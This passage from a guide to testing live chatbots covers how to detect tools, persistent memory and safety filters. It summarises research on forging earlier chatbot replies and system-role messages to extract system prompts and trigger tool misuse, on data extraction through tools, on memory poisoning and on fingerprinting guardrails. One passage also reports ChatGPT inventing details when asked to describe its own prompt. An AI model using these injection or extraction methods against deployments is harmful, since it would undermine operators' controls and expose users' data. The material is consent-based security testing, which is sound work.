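Kaya and colleagues wanted to know which tools live chatbots had, but avoided asking the chatbots because a question might trigger an action. The most widely used plugin in their study listed the active tools in the code of its chat window. During conversations, the traffic between the browser and the plugin's server also contained each tool call, the values the model had passed to the tool, and the tool's raw output.

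In April 2025, they found 144 chatbots with active tools among the plugin's users. Web search was active on 43 and the appointment service Calendly on 40, while 10 could send Slack notifications. Another 42 had tools that the website's developers had defined themselves, for example to track orders or pass a customer to a human.

About 7,600 websites used the plugin at the time, so roughly 2% had active tools. The plugin had introduced tools only two months earlier, so the share is probably higher now. Still, 2% is low enough to start by assuming that a small website's chatbot probably lacks tools, unless the site advertises a feature like order tracking.

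A tester should look at the page code and browser traffic before trying other probes. A visible tool call with its output is nearly as strong evidence of tool use as an effect on her own server. Finding no tool call is only weak evidence that the assistant doesn't use tools, because a better-designed plugin keeps these details server-side.

The same traffic revealed a security flaw. Eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser and sent it back with each new message without checking it for changes. A visitor could forge earlier replies from the chatbot. With seven of the eight plugins, a visitor could also add messages in the system role, which models treat as coming from the operator.

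Kaya and colleagues asked chatbots on 300 live websites for their system prompts. A plain request worked in 1% of cases, compared with 56% after the researchers added a forged system message and 55% after a forged reply. They also tried to make 11 models from 2024 and 2025 misuse a notification tool in a simulation. Ordinary user messages succeeded in 37% to 38% of runs, depending on the system prompt, and forged replies succeeded in 48% to 71%. System prompts with stricter limits on the chatbot's tasks didn't reduce these rates.

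After Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw, the most widely used plugin fixed it. The second most used remained vulnerable but began to log a warning. If the browser resends earlier messages with each new one, a tester who has the owner's consent can check for the flaw with a harmless edit. She changes the colour of a lamp in an earlier reply from her own session, then asks the chatbot which colour it mentioned. If it names the altered colour, the server accepts edited history. None of the affected plugins' dashboards showed forged messages, so a dashboard transcript isn't a reliable record of what the model received.

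### Why an assistant may not use a tool it has

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models 310 tasks that required outside tools and measured the Jaccard overlap between the tools each model called and the tools the task needed. The average score ranged from 55.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 97.2% for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode, with GPT-5.5 at 93.9%. When asked only which tools were necessary, every model scored above 96%, so the failures came mostly from not acting on a correct judgement.

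These scores suggest that a tester could miss an existing tool in almost half of her sessions with some models and in very few with others. They aren't exact detection rates, because unnecessary calls also lower them. On tasks that mixed questions needing a tool with questions the model could answer itself, scores fell to between 36% and 57%, partly because models made unnecessary calls. A probe should therefore ask for only one thing.

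Whether an assistant calls a tool can depend even more on the wording of the request than on the model. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied Qwen3-8B, a small model that begins every tool call with a special token, so they could measure the probability of a call directly. On 200 coding tasks, that probability averaged 0.85 for neutral requests but only 0.004 for requests with verbs such as "discuss" or "explore".

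If every session had the average probability of a tool call, a tester who sent ten "discuss" requests would have a 96% chance of seeing none. With neutral requests, that chance would be about 2% after two sessions. A probe should use words such as "fetch", "run" or "retrieve".

Gong and colleagues traced the effect to the model's internal activity, where the instructions and the template for writing tool calls create a strong tendency to call a tool and analysis verbs suppress it. They could switch calls on or off by adding or subtracting one pattern of this activity, which they call the tool-call vector. In long conversations with 16 to 43 available tools, subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it caused calls in 70.0% of turns that would otherwise have been text. They found the same mechanism in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families but didn't test the largest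 commercial models, where wording may matter less.

An assistant can also have a tool that the model can't see when the tester asks about it. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes a filter that shows the model only the tool that the next step requires. If a user asks to move a dentist appointment, the filter first shows a tool for searching the calendar, and shows the tool for changing an appointment only after the search has found the right one. In simulated tasks, the filter reduced the number of visible tools from 100 to one per step and cut token use by about 90%. The tests used invented tools and outputs, so the results don't show how common such filters are in practice.

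Existing software can hide tools too. *ToolRegistry* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) presents an open-source library that lets an operator disable a tool while keeping it registered. This hides the tool from the model, but the operator can turn it back on at any time. The library can also hold back tools in a large collection until the model searches for them. A tester who asks an assistant to list its tools will miss the hidden ones, so she should give it a realistic task and follow it through to the last step. She should also date any negative result in her report, since the operator could enable the tool the next day.

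Sometimes the assistant uses a different tool than expected to answer the question. Zang and colleagues call this tool-selection uncertainty, and give the example of a support agent that answers a question about refund rules from a product FAQ instead of the refund policy. The answer may be correct, but it gives the wrong impression of which tool the assistant used. If the owner puts a different canary in each source, the canary in the reply shows which source the assistant used.

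The model may shorten a question before passing it to a tool. For example, a detailed description of symptoms can become a search for "headache". A long or unusual phrase in a probe may therefore never reach the tool. Names, identification numbers and field values are more likely to get through, so a short order number makes a better probe than a description of the order.

Zang and colleagues studied these problems to extract data. Their method, ToolSiphon, asks an agent ordinary-looking questions. On average, it recovered 74.3% of the records behind a chosen tool when it had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66.3% when it didn't. A tester who confirms that a tool can read a private collection should stop after a few test records and keep the finding confidential.

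### Invented tools and results

A model that doesn't call a tool it needs may answer from memory or make something up. Li and colleagues name invented and outdated answers as the typical results of too little tool use. An assistant with no tools can write the same kinds of answer, so a fluent reply about a web page doesn't show that the assistant fetched the page.

A model can write a plausible summary of a page without reading it if the address contains words such as "oak-table-care". The tester could put a text about brass bells at that address, so that a summary about oak tables would be an invention. As a control, she can also ask about an address on her server where no page exists. If the assistant summarises it anyway, she shouldn't count any summary without a canary as a positive.

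A chatbot's list of its tools can be wrong for similar reasons. Kaya and colleagues found that one plugin adds the instructions for each tool to the system prompt, so a chatbot could keep describing a tool after its connection had failed. They also tried to identify the models behind chatbots by asking for their knowledge cutoff dates, but gave up because many chatbots instead gave dates from the operator's documents or instructions.

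An assistant may also display a made-up tool call with a tool name and a realistic result. Testers can distinguish it from a real call only if the result includes a value they can check independently.

### Four probes on one chatbot

In this invented example, a tester runs four probes on the furniture shop's chatbot, each in ten new sessions with varied wording. She and the owner agreed on the controls beforehand.

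| Probe | Result | Control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a page at a new address | No visits | Test copy with a fetch tool: 9 visits in 10 sessions | Probably can't fetch pages |
| Hash a new random string | 10 refusals | Bare model: 10 wrong answers | Undecided |
| Give a delivery code changed during the conversation | 7 correct codes | Second account: no correct codes | Can look up orders |
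| List the tools | Refund tool named 8 times | Similar chatbot without one: named 5 times | Weak sign of a refund tool |

If the ten sessions were independent, the lack of visits would rule out with 95% confidence a fetch tool that the chatbot uses in more than about 26% of such sessions. The greater risk is that something blocks visits in every session, such as a rule against unknown addresses. The tester should therefore repeat the probe with a page that has been public for months.

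She can't tell from the refusals whether the chatbot lacks code execution or is limited to questions about furniture. She can first check that the model gets a long calculation about a furniture order wrong without tools, then give the same calculation to the chatbot.

A single correct eight-digit delivery code would have shown that something had read the order record. The three failures don't rule out a working tool, because some models often don't use the tools they need. If the chatbot gave the old code in the failed sessions, the shop's software may also load orders at login.

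The list of tools gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which would raise a tester's estimate of the chance of a refund tool from 30% to 41%. The tester asks the owner whether the tool exists and, with the owner's consent, requests a refund for an invented order in the test copy. If the payment record changes, the tool is present, whatever the chatbot replies.

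## Testing whether the assistant remembers

A chatbot that looks up an order reads a record the shop already keeps, whereas persistent memory requires the software to keep its own notes. Users also say an assistant "remembers" when it is only reading earlier messages in the same chat. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes any kind of memory by where it is, how long it lasts, how information gets in and how the model reads it. A tester can tell the kinds apart by planting a fact, then changing one condition at a time and seeing when the assistant stops recalling it.

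### Five things people call memory

The context window is the text the model reads before each reply, including the earlier turns of the conversation. The model keeps nothing between replies, so other software has to resend those turns each time. On some websites the visitor's browser stores and resends them, which is why visitors could forge earlier replies in the plugins Kaya and colleagues examined. In a long conversation, the software may replace the oldest turns with a summary. Persistent memory carries information into new conversations with the same user, and a shared store can carry it to other users.

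| To tell apart | Test | Sign of the first | Sign of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window only, or history in the browser | Reload the page and ask for a planted word | Word lost | Word kept, and the browser resends the earlier turns |
| History in the browser, or a summary | Make the conversation very long, then ask for the word and its topic | Both kept | Topic kept, exact word lost |
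| A summary, or persistent memory for one user | Start a new conversation in the same account | Word lost | Word kept |
| Persistent memory for one user, or a shared store | Ask from a second test account | Word lost | Word kept |

If the assistant still remembers the word after a page reload but the browser sends only the newest message, the operator's server holds the history. Clearing the browser's data doesn't show whether the history is stored in the browser or on the server, because it also deletes the cookie the server uses to identify the visitor.

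The summary test needs a control, since models also overlook details in long texts. The tester can paste the whole conversation into the bare model and ask it for the word. She should also check in the browser traffic that a new conversation has a new identifier, because a "new chat" button may only clear the screen.

### The two-account test

The main test for persistent memory uses two accounts that differ only in whether the tester has told the assistant a particular fact. Suppose the furniture shop's customers can log in. The tester opens two accounts with the same settings and uses both from the same place. She names an imaginary holiday cottage Pepper Anvil, using two words drawn at random.

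1. She asks each account to write a delivery label for her cottage. Neither should produce the name.
2. In the first account, she mentions the cottage's name during a conversation about lamps. In the second, she has the same conversation without the name.
3. After a delay, she opens a new conversation in each account and asks for the label again.

If only the first account gives "Pepper Anvil", the software carried the name from one conversation to the next. The question should be one whose answer would change if the assistant used the remembered fact, because an assistant may ignore a memory it doesn't need. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 description of ChatGPT's memory, gives a good example. A question about "my underwater photography setup" gets a general shopping list without memory, but with memory the reply names the user's camera and recommends parts that fit it.

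The fact should also be invented, because the assistant may already know a real one from its training. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark that used real names, on which leading models answered 70–85% of the memory questions from their training alone. In the paper's own comparison of memory systems, Spencer chose invented facts before generating any conversations and included a control without memory.

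The tester's question must not contain the name, but a successful reply will, and the software may then save the name again. She therefore needs a new fact for each delay, unless she can ask in a chat that reads memory without writing to it, as ChatGPT's temporary chats can. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the user decides at the start whether a temporary chat may use existing memories, and the chat never creates or updates any. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, described temporary chats as not using memory at all. A tester who wants a temporary chat as a no-memory control now has to select "Unpersonalized".

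Claude has a similar switch, described in Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. When a user turns memory off for a single chat, Claude neither uses nor saves memories there and doesn't search past chats. A tester can use such a chat as a control within the same account. The chat stays in the user's history, though, and later chats can find it by searching, so it isn't suitable for entering facts that should leave no trace.

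### What to plant, and how long to wait

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the harm that long-term memory can do, briefly describes when assistants save memories. It gives ChatGPT as an example of saving at each turn of a conversation, and Claude as an example of saving at the end of each session.

That description no longer matches the companies' documentation. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude has added topics to memory during the chat since August 25, 2026, instead of summarising the chat afterwards. A small number of business customers still have an older version that updates a summary every 24 hours. ChatGPT originally saved memories only during conversations, and usually needed a strong cue such as "remember". Since April 2025 it has also had a background process that draws memories from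 many past chats, so it may save something long after the conversation. OpenAI built a new memory system on that process in June 2026.

A tester should vary how long she waits before asking about a fact, what kind of fact it is, and whether she asks the assistant to remember it. She should use a different fact for each combination.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Recalled after ten minutes | The software saved it during the chat, or can search past chats |
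| Recalled after two days but not after ten minutes | A background process saved it |
| Recalled only if she asked the assistant to remember it | The software saves mainly on request |
| Preference recalled, random code not | The software selects what seems useful |
| Recalled after two days but not after two months | The software dropped or replaced it |

The best first test is to ask the assistant to remember a fact. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats and recommends saved memories for anything the user always wants kept.

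An assistant with memory can still fail to recall a fact, so one miss is weak evidence that it has no memory. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT's success rate at recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. If recall of each fact were independent, the chance of missing all three of three facts would be 20% at the 2024 rate and 0.5% at the 2026 rate. These are OpenAI's own results, probably on facts worth remembering, and ChatGPT is likely to recall a random code less often.

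Spencer separately measured how many facts the software saved. One system saved 84.5% and another 74.6%. In a memory with a fixed size limit, recall of early facts fell from 96.3% after three weeks of history to 72.2% after nine, because newer entries had replaced older ones.

Some facts make bad tests because the software deliberately keeps them out of memory. By default, Claude doesn't save information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects, and it never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers. A test fact that looks like a passport number therefore wouldn't be saved even with memory on. A refusal can still be informative, because the first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, the interface shows a notice offering to change the setting.

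### How many correct answers are enough

One correct answer is enough to show that the assistant remembers a name like Pepper Anvil. Two words from a list of 5,000 can form 25 million pairs, so an assistant that guessed 20 times would still have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

The software may not bother to save such a name, however, and the tester may have to plant more ordinary facts. She could invent 12 details about the cottage, such as the colour of the hall, and draw each at random from four options. Later she asks 12 multiple-choice questions. If the assistant has no memory, the probability of nine or more correct answers is

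$$P(X \ge 9) = \sum_{k=9}^{12}\binom{12}{k}\,0.25^k\,0.75^{12-k} \approx 0.0004$$

An assistant without memory would match six or more details by luck about 5% of the time, and seven or more about 1.4% of the time. These figures depend on the random draw. If the tester chose the colours herself, she might pick the ones that models also favour. With a random draw, such an assistant matches each detail with probability 1/4, even if it always answers "white".

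She can also turn the result into a likelihood ratio. An assistant that recalls 80% of the details and guesses the rest would get 85% right. Exactly nine correct answers would then be about 490 times as likely with memory as without it. The calculation assumes the software saves each detail independently, so she should spread the details over several conversations. She should also ask each question only once, because asking it puts all four options into the account's history.

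Other facts only make some answers more likely. Suppose the tester uses the first account to tell the assistant that she avoids glass lamps, then asks for a lamp suggestion in ten new conversations on each account. The assistant suggests a lamp without glass nine times on the first account and twice on the second. If it were equally likely to suggest one on either account, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would occur about 0.3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

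### Deleting the fact and asking again

Deleting a fact shows where the software keeps it and whether the delete function works. The tester should first tell the assistant a second fact that she won't delete. If both disappear, the cause may be a changed setting or a full memory rather than the deletion.

She first deletes the conversation where she planted the fact and any where the assistant repeated it, then asks again. If the assistant still gives the fact, the software has probably stored a separate copy. She then deletes the memory entry and asks once more. If there's no settings page, as on most shop websites, the owner has to delete the record for her.

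What counts as a failure depends on the product. Claude's current memory keeps its entries when the user deletes the chat they came from. The older version's summary dropped deleted conversations within 24 hours, according to an August 2026 version of the same Anthropic page. Remembering a fact two days after its chat was deleted is therefore a fault only in the older version.

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, and the same detail may also be in an uploaded file or a connected app such as Gmail. OpenAI warns that deletions may not take effect immediately, so a tester who still gets a deleted fact an hour later should try again the next day and after a few weeks. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but does not delete the original.

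Even a successful test shows only that the fact no longer reaches the model. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and nobody could detect those logs by chatting.

### Sharing between accounts

If the second account produces "Pepper Anvil", the name has crossed from one user to another. The tester should repeat the test in the other direction with a new name. She must use only her own accounts and never ask for anything a real customer might have said.

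The accounts may be linked in a way she has overlooked. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* confirms that merging a personal account into a business workspace also merges its memories. An operator might also deliberately let several accounts share a memory store, for example those of one company's staff.

Large providers are unlikely to share memory between users by accident. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Isolated but Exposed* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 tie each user's memory to a unique identifier, whereas earlier attacks on memory relied on a shared store. A small company's software may not have that separation. If the test reveals a shared store, the owner should remove the planted name at once and treat the finding as urgent, because memory poisoning (getting false or hostile text saved) could affect every user.

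### Loaded into every prompt, or searched when needed

An assistant can put everything it has saved about a user into every prompt, or select memories that fit the question. Pulipaka and colleagues describe the first design, which they attribute to many deployed systems, as

$$p = [\mathcal{M}_u \parallel q]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_u$ is the full set of memories about user $u$, $q$ is the new question, $p$ is the prompt and $\parallel$ joins the texts. With this design, a memory can influence the answer to an unrelated question, whereas a search should leave irrelevant memories out.

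*PersistBench* shows how often that influence becomes visible. It gave 18 models memories along with questions to which some of the memories were irrelevant, and counted a case if at least one of three replies used a memory inappropriately. The share of cases counted ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, with a median of 53%. These cases were chosen to be difficult, and swapping the memories between cases at random cut the rates by a factor of 2 to 12. The reply to an ordinary unrelated question will therefore often show no sign of the memories, even if the whole block is in the prompt.

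Selecting memories doesn't always remove the influence either. When a separate model chose which memories to include, the average rate only fell from 50% to 31%, so a visible influence is only about 1.6 times as likely with a full block as with selected memories. Selecting by embedding similarity with a strict threshold brought the rate down to 0%, but the models then failed to make full use of helpful memories 97% of the time.

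A preference that applies to every answer makes a better probe. From the first account, the tester could tell the assistant that she likes answers to end with the name of a tree, then ask about postage in a new conversation. If the reply ends with "larch" and the second account's reply doesn't end with a tree, the preference was probably in the prompt from the start, since a search for memories about postage wouldn't find it. However, a model that selects memories might still include such a general preference every time.

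She can also find out when the software reads the memory:

1. She opens a conversation in the first account and leaves it open.
2. In another window, she plants a new fact.
3. She checks that a third, new conversation can recall it, then asks in the one she left open.

If the assistant recalls the fact only in the new conversation, the software probably loads memories once, at the start of each conversation. Coralogix, a software company, documents this design for its assistant Olly. If the assistant also recalls the fact in the old conversation, the software looked it up or refreshed the loaded memories after that conversation began.

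Some products use more than one method. Claude has saved topics and can also search past chats, and those searches appear as tool calls with links to the original chats. OpenAI says ChatGPT searches a user's history when context is likely to help, not for every reply. A list of sources may appear under the reply, but it can omit some of what shaped the answer.

### Rehberger's reconstruction of ChatGPT's memory

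When ChatGPT began to refer to past chats in April 2025, OpenAI didn't explain how the feature worked. Willison guessed that it searched the user's history. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, investigated and reached a different conclusion in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025).

Rehberger asked the model to outline its own system prompt and then to list the parts that concerned him. He found six:

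- saved memories, each with a date
- his presumed preferences for how ChatGPT should answer
- notes on topics from past conversations
- facts about him, such as his name, his city and his work
- about 40 recent chats, each with a time, a short title and everything he had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies
- technical data, such as his device, his country and the age of his account

Some of the model's description was false. One outline mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that never happened, and the model sometimes copied entries from later sections into the list of saved memories. Rehberger's comparison of two accounts makes the rest more credible. His main account had 14 facts about him and eight notes on past topics. In an account he had hardly used until a few weeks before, the facts section read "Nothing yet" and there were no topic notes. An invented profile would be unlikely to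 match each account's history so closely.

To check for a search function, he asked about three distinctive conversations from about a year earlier. ChatGPT recalled none of them. At the 95% confidence level, three misses rule out only a search that succeeds more than 63% of the time. But they fit the other evidence, which pointed to a profile and a list of recent chats in the prompt.

A tester could check two of his findings without asking for the prompt. She could have ChatGPT invent one word and type another herself, then ask for both in a new conversation. If the software stores only the user's messages, ChatGPT should recall only the word she typed. She could also mention one word and ask for it 30 chats later, then mention another and ask for it 50 chats later. If ChatGPT recalls the first word but not the second, that would support the limit of about 40 chats, provided the software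 hasn't also saved the first word in the profile.

Rehberger's description is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since replaced the system it covers. But *PersistBench* still relies on it for its account of when ChatGPT saves memories and for the system prompt used in its experiments.

### Settings, location and profile data

Account settings are a common cause of false negatives. An organisation on one of Claude's business plans can turn memory off for everyone, and in older organisations it stays off for each member until that member turns it on. Projects can also keep their memories separate from other chats, so the tester should plant the fact and ask for it outside any project. She should screenshot the settings in both accounts before recording a negative result.

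Conversations held while Claude's memory is paused don't enter it later, but in ChatGPT, chats that remain in the history can produce new memories once the user turns memory back on. A fact planted in ChatGPT with memory off may therefore turn up weeks later in a chat meant to serve as a clean control.

False positives often come from data the user never typed into a chat. The technical section that Rehberger found included the name on the account, the local hour, the country, the browser and whether the screen was in dark mode. An assistant that greets a customer by name or mentions the weather in her country may have no memory of her. Custom instructions, which a user writes once in the settings, can also cause false positives.

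It helps to run both accounts on the same device and from the same place, so that device and location data affect both alike. Account names need more care because they may differ. A planted fact should be unrelated to anything in either profile.

Memory can also spoil tests of other components. Willison had to restart an experiment after he realised that ChatGPT could get his location, Half Moon Bay in California, from his earlier chats. Similarly, if a tester has already asked an assistant about a canary document, the assistant may take the part number from memory instead of retrieving it from the document. Once she has found persistent memory, she should run the remaining probes from new accounts or with memory off.

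## Testing whether guardrails are running, and where

A guardrail can spoil any of the tests described so far, because a blocked probe looks much like a missing component. If the furniture shop's chatbot declines to read a web page, it may have no fetch tool, or a filter may have stopped the message before it reached the model. The tester needs to know what caused the refusal before she can interpret the result.

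### Where a refusal can come from

Suppose she asks how to strip old lead paint from a chair, and the chatbot replies "Sorry, I can't help with that." The model may have learned in training to avoid the subject, or the system prompt may limit it to the shop's own products. The reply may also come from a filter. Some filters look for words on a list, and others use a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe. A filter can also send the question to another model instead of refusing it.

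| Source | Typical sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training | The wording varies and refers to the question | The bare model refuses too |
| System prompt | The wording varies and often mentions what the chatbot is for | The bare model answers, but refuses under a similar system prompt |
| Word list | One word causes a block in any sentence | The same sentence without the word gets an answer |
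| Classifier on the input | The same message every time, or an error, with no reply text before it | The bare model answers the same harmless text |
| Classifier on the output | Text appears, then stops or vanishes | Other replies to the same question get through |
| Switch to another model | An answer arrives, but in a different style or of a different quality | The usual style returns in a new conversation on another subject |

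Rephrasing the question and comparing the refusals is the quickest test. Identical refusals suggest a filter, which usually returns preset text, because a model rarely words a refusal the same way ten times. But a system prompt can also specify the exact wording, so identical refusals don't prove that a filter is running.

To help tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, the tester can ask about the lead paint and the shop's opening hours in the same message. A model that declines the first question can still answer the second, but a filter that blocks the message prevents both answers. If the reply includes the opening hours, the refusal very probably came from the model. If it contains only the stock sentence, a filter is more likely, although some models also reject the whole message.

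If a chatbot on a company's website refuses a question, the system prompt is the first thing to suspect. Nearly all the system prompts Kaya and colleagues obtained include instructions to reject off-topic questions, so the tester should ask about something the chatbot is supposed to discuss.

### Stop reasons and error codes

A tester with API access can often tell from the response where a refusal came from. On Azure OpenAI, a 400 error for unsafe content means the filter rejected the prompt. If the filter rejects the reply, the status code is 200 and the field that gives the reason for stopping contains `content_filter`, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

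Anthropic's refusals have the same stop reason, `refusal`, on both the input and output sides, so the tester has to check whether any text came first. According to OpenAI's description of the response format, an incomplete response in its own API can carry the reason `content_filter` or `max_output_tokens`. `max_output_tokens` means the reply reached its length limit, which a tester could otherwise mistake for a block.

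Anthropic sorts its classifier refusals into five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. A tester can trigger the fourth by accident if she asks a Claude-based assistant to write out its full reasoning, perhaps to see whether it searched for something. She can safely ask for a short explanation instead. The same wording in the operator's system prompt or a tool description can also trigger a refusal, even if the user's message is innocent.

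Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about refusals that the model itself writes. *Handle streaming refusals* lists them as ordinary text, which would make the stop reason `refusal` a clear sign of a classifier. Anthropic's billing guide states that model-written and classifier refusals both produce this stop reason, and that the category identifies the classifier. A named category is therefore strong evidence of a classifier, but a refusal without one is ambiguous because classifier refusals can also lack a category.

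Software between the tester and the provider can rename these codes. According to its documentation, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, reports a Claude refusal as `content_filter`. A tester who sees only that value might conclude that the assistant runs on Azure. Saving the provider's raw response, where it is available, helps prevent this mistake.

A finished chat product shows notices instead of codes. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra check can delay a ChatGPT reply, which may then continue or not appear. An earlier version of the page gives the fixed wording that users may see, such as "This content can’t be shown", and says the message can depend on recent account activity. An account that has sent many borderline probes may therefore get blocks that an ordinary customer wouldn't. If a block appears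 late in an assessment, the tester should repeat the probe once from a fresh test account.

### Harmless text that resembles forbidden text

Many filters block harmless sentences that share words with harmful ones, so a tester can set one off without asking for anything dangerous. For the furniture shop, she could ask how to kill woodworm in an oak table, how to blow up an air bed, or which lamp is best for shooting portraits. A capable model will normally answer all three, so a refusal suggests that something other than the model intervened.

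*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured how much a filter changes the refusal rate. The researchers sent a model 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a public set of questions written to look unsafe. Without a filter, the model refused three of them (1.2%). With a filter on the input, refusals rose to 27 (10.8%), and most came from the filter itself.

The researchers also sent 200 unsafe prompts from the same set. The model failed to answer 22 of them without the filter and 185 with it, 8.4 times as many. A refusal of a harmless prompt was therefore about as informative as a refusal of a harmful one, but a tester has to send more harmless prompts to get a refusal.

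At these rates, 50 harmless prompts would produce at least three refusals about 92% of the time with the filter and 2% of the time without it, if each refusal is independent of the others. These figures come from one filter at one setting, and a more lenient filter might block none of the 50. It also helps to send the same prompts to the bare model, with a plausible system prompt, as a control. The most useful prompts are the ones the control answers every time and the chatbot refuses every time.

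She should read the refusals herself. The researchers counted refusals with a program that looks for typical phrases, and one of the three it counted without the filter was actually a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

**Word list or classifier.** A word list reacts to a word wherever it appears. If the chatbot blocks "kill woodworm", "kill the lights" and "dressed to kill", but answers the same three questions without the word, a list is the likely cause. A classifier takes the whole sentence into account, so it will probably block some of these and allow others. Its mistakes can also be much harder to explain. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's website, a developer reports that the filter blocked a French sentence about asking users whether they prefer formal or informal address. The error message gave the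 reason as medium-severity sexual content. A model would be very unlikely to refuse that sentence for that reason, so an absurd block like this is good evidence of a separate filter.

**Risks to the owner's account.** Providers may treat repeated borderline requests as misuse. OpenAI's guidance for developers using GPT-5 describes a classifier that assigns requests to risk levels. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. For a website chatbot, that organisation is the shop or its supplier, so careless testing could shut down the chatbot for every customer. The tester should agree with the owner on a maximum number of borderline probes and stop if a warning arrives.

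**Test strings.** A tester could avoid this risk by using a string that the provider publishes for testing refusals. Anthropic offered one in the September 2025 version of its page on streaming refusals, for developers to check how their software handled a refusal. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, it stopped working by May 2026, and the current page no longer mentions it. A tester who finds the string in an old guide should expect a normal reply, which doesn't show whether a classifier is present.

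### Input side or output side

If the shop's filter accepts custom words, the owner can make a test string for this one assistant. The owner invents a lamp called the Brellowick, item number 4471, and adds its description to the test copy's document store. The tester runs the three probes in the table before and after the owner adds "Brellowick" to the list of blocked words. All three should get normal answers the first time.

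| Probe | Where the word appears | What a new block suggests |
|---|---|---|
| She mentions a dog called Brellowick and asks for the opening hours | In her message | The filter checks user messages |
| She asks for the name of item 4471 | In the retrieved passage and the reply | The filter checks one of the two |
| She asks for the height of item 4471 | In the retrieved passage only | The filter checks retrieved passages |

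If the chatbot can give the lamp's height but not its name, the filter is checking replies. The model might include the lamp's name in its answer about the height, or greet the dog by name, so the tester should run each probe in several sessions. The result applies only to the word list, because a classifier in the same product may check different texts.

Classifiers are easiest to detect when an assistant streams its reply, as many do, displaying the text while the model is still writing. Azure keeps sending text until its filter detects a problem, so a flagged reply stops partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text after a refusal, so a chat page may show two sentences and then delete them. Recording the screen or saving the browser traffic preserves the deleted text, which may be the only evidence that the model had begun to answer.

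A broken connection can cut off an answer just as a filter can. To tell the two apart, a tester can ask the same question five times, then ask five harmless questions that need equally long answers. If only the answers to the repeated question break off, and always around the same topic, a filter is the better explanation.

The Azure API offers another test, because one request can return several replies, each with its own stop reason. If the filter stops one of three replies and passes the others, it must have reacted to that reply, since all three came from the same accepted prompt.

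A request can go unblocked even on a service that normally uses a filter. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the service completes the request without filtering it. The API response then includes an error message about the filter, but a website visitor sees an ordinary answer. A tester should repeat the probe on another day before reporting that no filter is running. Blocked requests can also take a different amount of time than answered ones, but response times need a separate test design.

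Anthropic also warns developers that refusals will continue until they remove or reword the refused message. One block can therefore look like several unless the tester starts a new conversation.

### Identifying a known guardrail with AP-Test

These probes can show that some guardrail is present. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AP-Test, a method intended to identify which one. It uses harmless prompts that one known guardrail wrongly flags as unsafe but that other guardrails and the models themselves accept. If an assistant refuses most of these prompts, it probably contains that guardrail.

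A buyer could use such a test to check that a supplier runs the guardrail it promised. Yang and colleagues add that a guardrail's developer could use it to detect unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that attackers benefit from knowing which guardrail they face, so a tester should share the result only with the owner.

The researchers need a copy of the candidate guardrail to prepare the prompts, which is why the method covers guardrails that anyone can download. The test then has three steps:

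1. The tester sends the prepared prompts to her own copy of the guardrail and records the share that it flags, $r_t$.
2. For the input test, she sends the same prompts to the assistant and records the share that it refuses, $r$.
3. If the input test is negative, she runs the output test by asking the assistant to repeat each prompt. A guardrail on the output side then reads the same text in the model's reply.

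The third step is necessary because an outsider can't write directly to an output guardrail. The input test comes first because a request to repeat a prompt must also pass through the input guardrail. The procedure stops if the input test is positive, so it doesn't show whether the same guardrail also checks the output.

Both tests use the match score:

$$\text{MS} = \left(\frac{\min(r, r_t)}{r_t}\right)^{\lambda}$$

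The exponent $\lambda$ is at least 1, and Yang and colleagues set it to 2. They conclude that the guardrail is present if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the guardrail flags 90% of the prompts when the tester queries it directly, so that $r_t = 0.9$. An assistant that refuses 60% of them scores $(0.6/0.9)^2$, or 0.44, a negative result. One that refuses 70% scores 0.60, a positive result. With $\lambda = 2$, a positive result requires the assistant to refuse at least about 71% as many prompts as the guardrail flags.

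With this score, the tester can choose a threshold without a collection of other guardrails. But the minimum in the formula caps the score at 1, so an assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect score for every candidate.

### What AP-Test found

Yang and colleagues prepared prompts for four candidate guardrails, starting from 50 simple questions for each. The candidates were WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard, Meta's family of guardrail models. They then built 11 assistants on each of two models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. On each model, one assistant had no guardrail and the other ten each had a different one: the four candidates, three sizes of Google's ShieldGemma, two versions of Nvidia's Aegis, and GPT-4o instructed to act as a filter.

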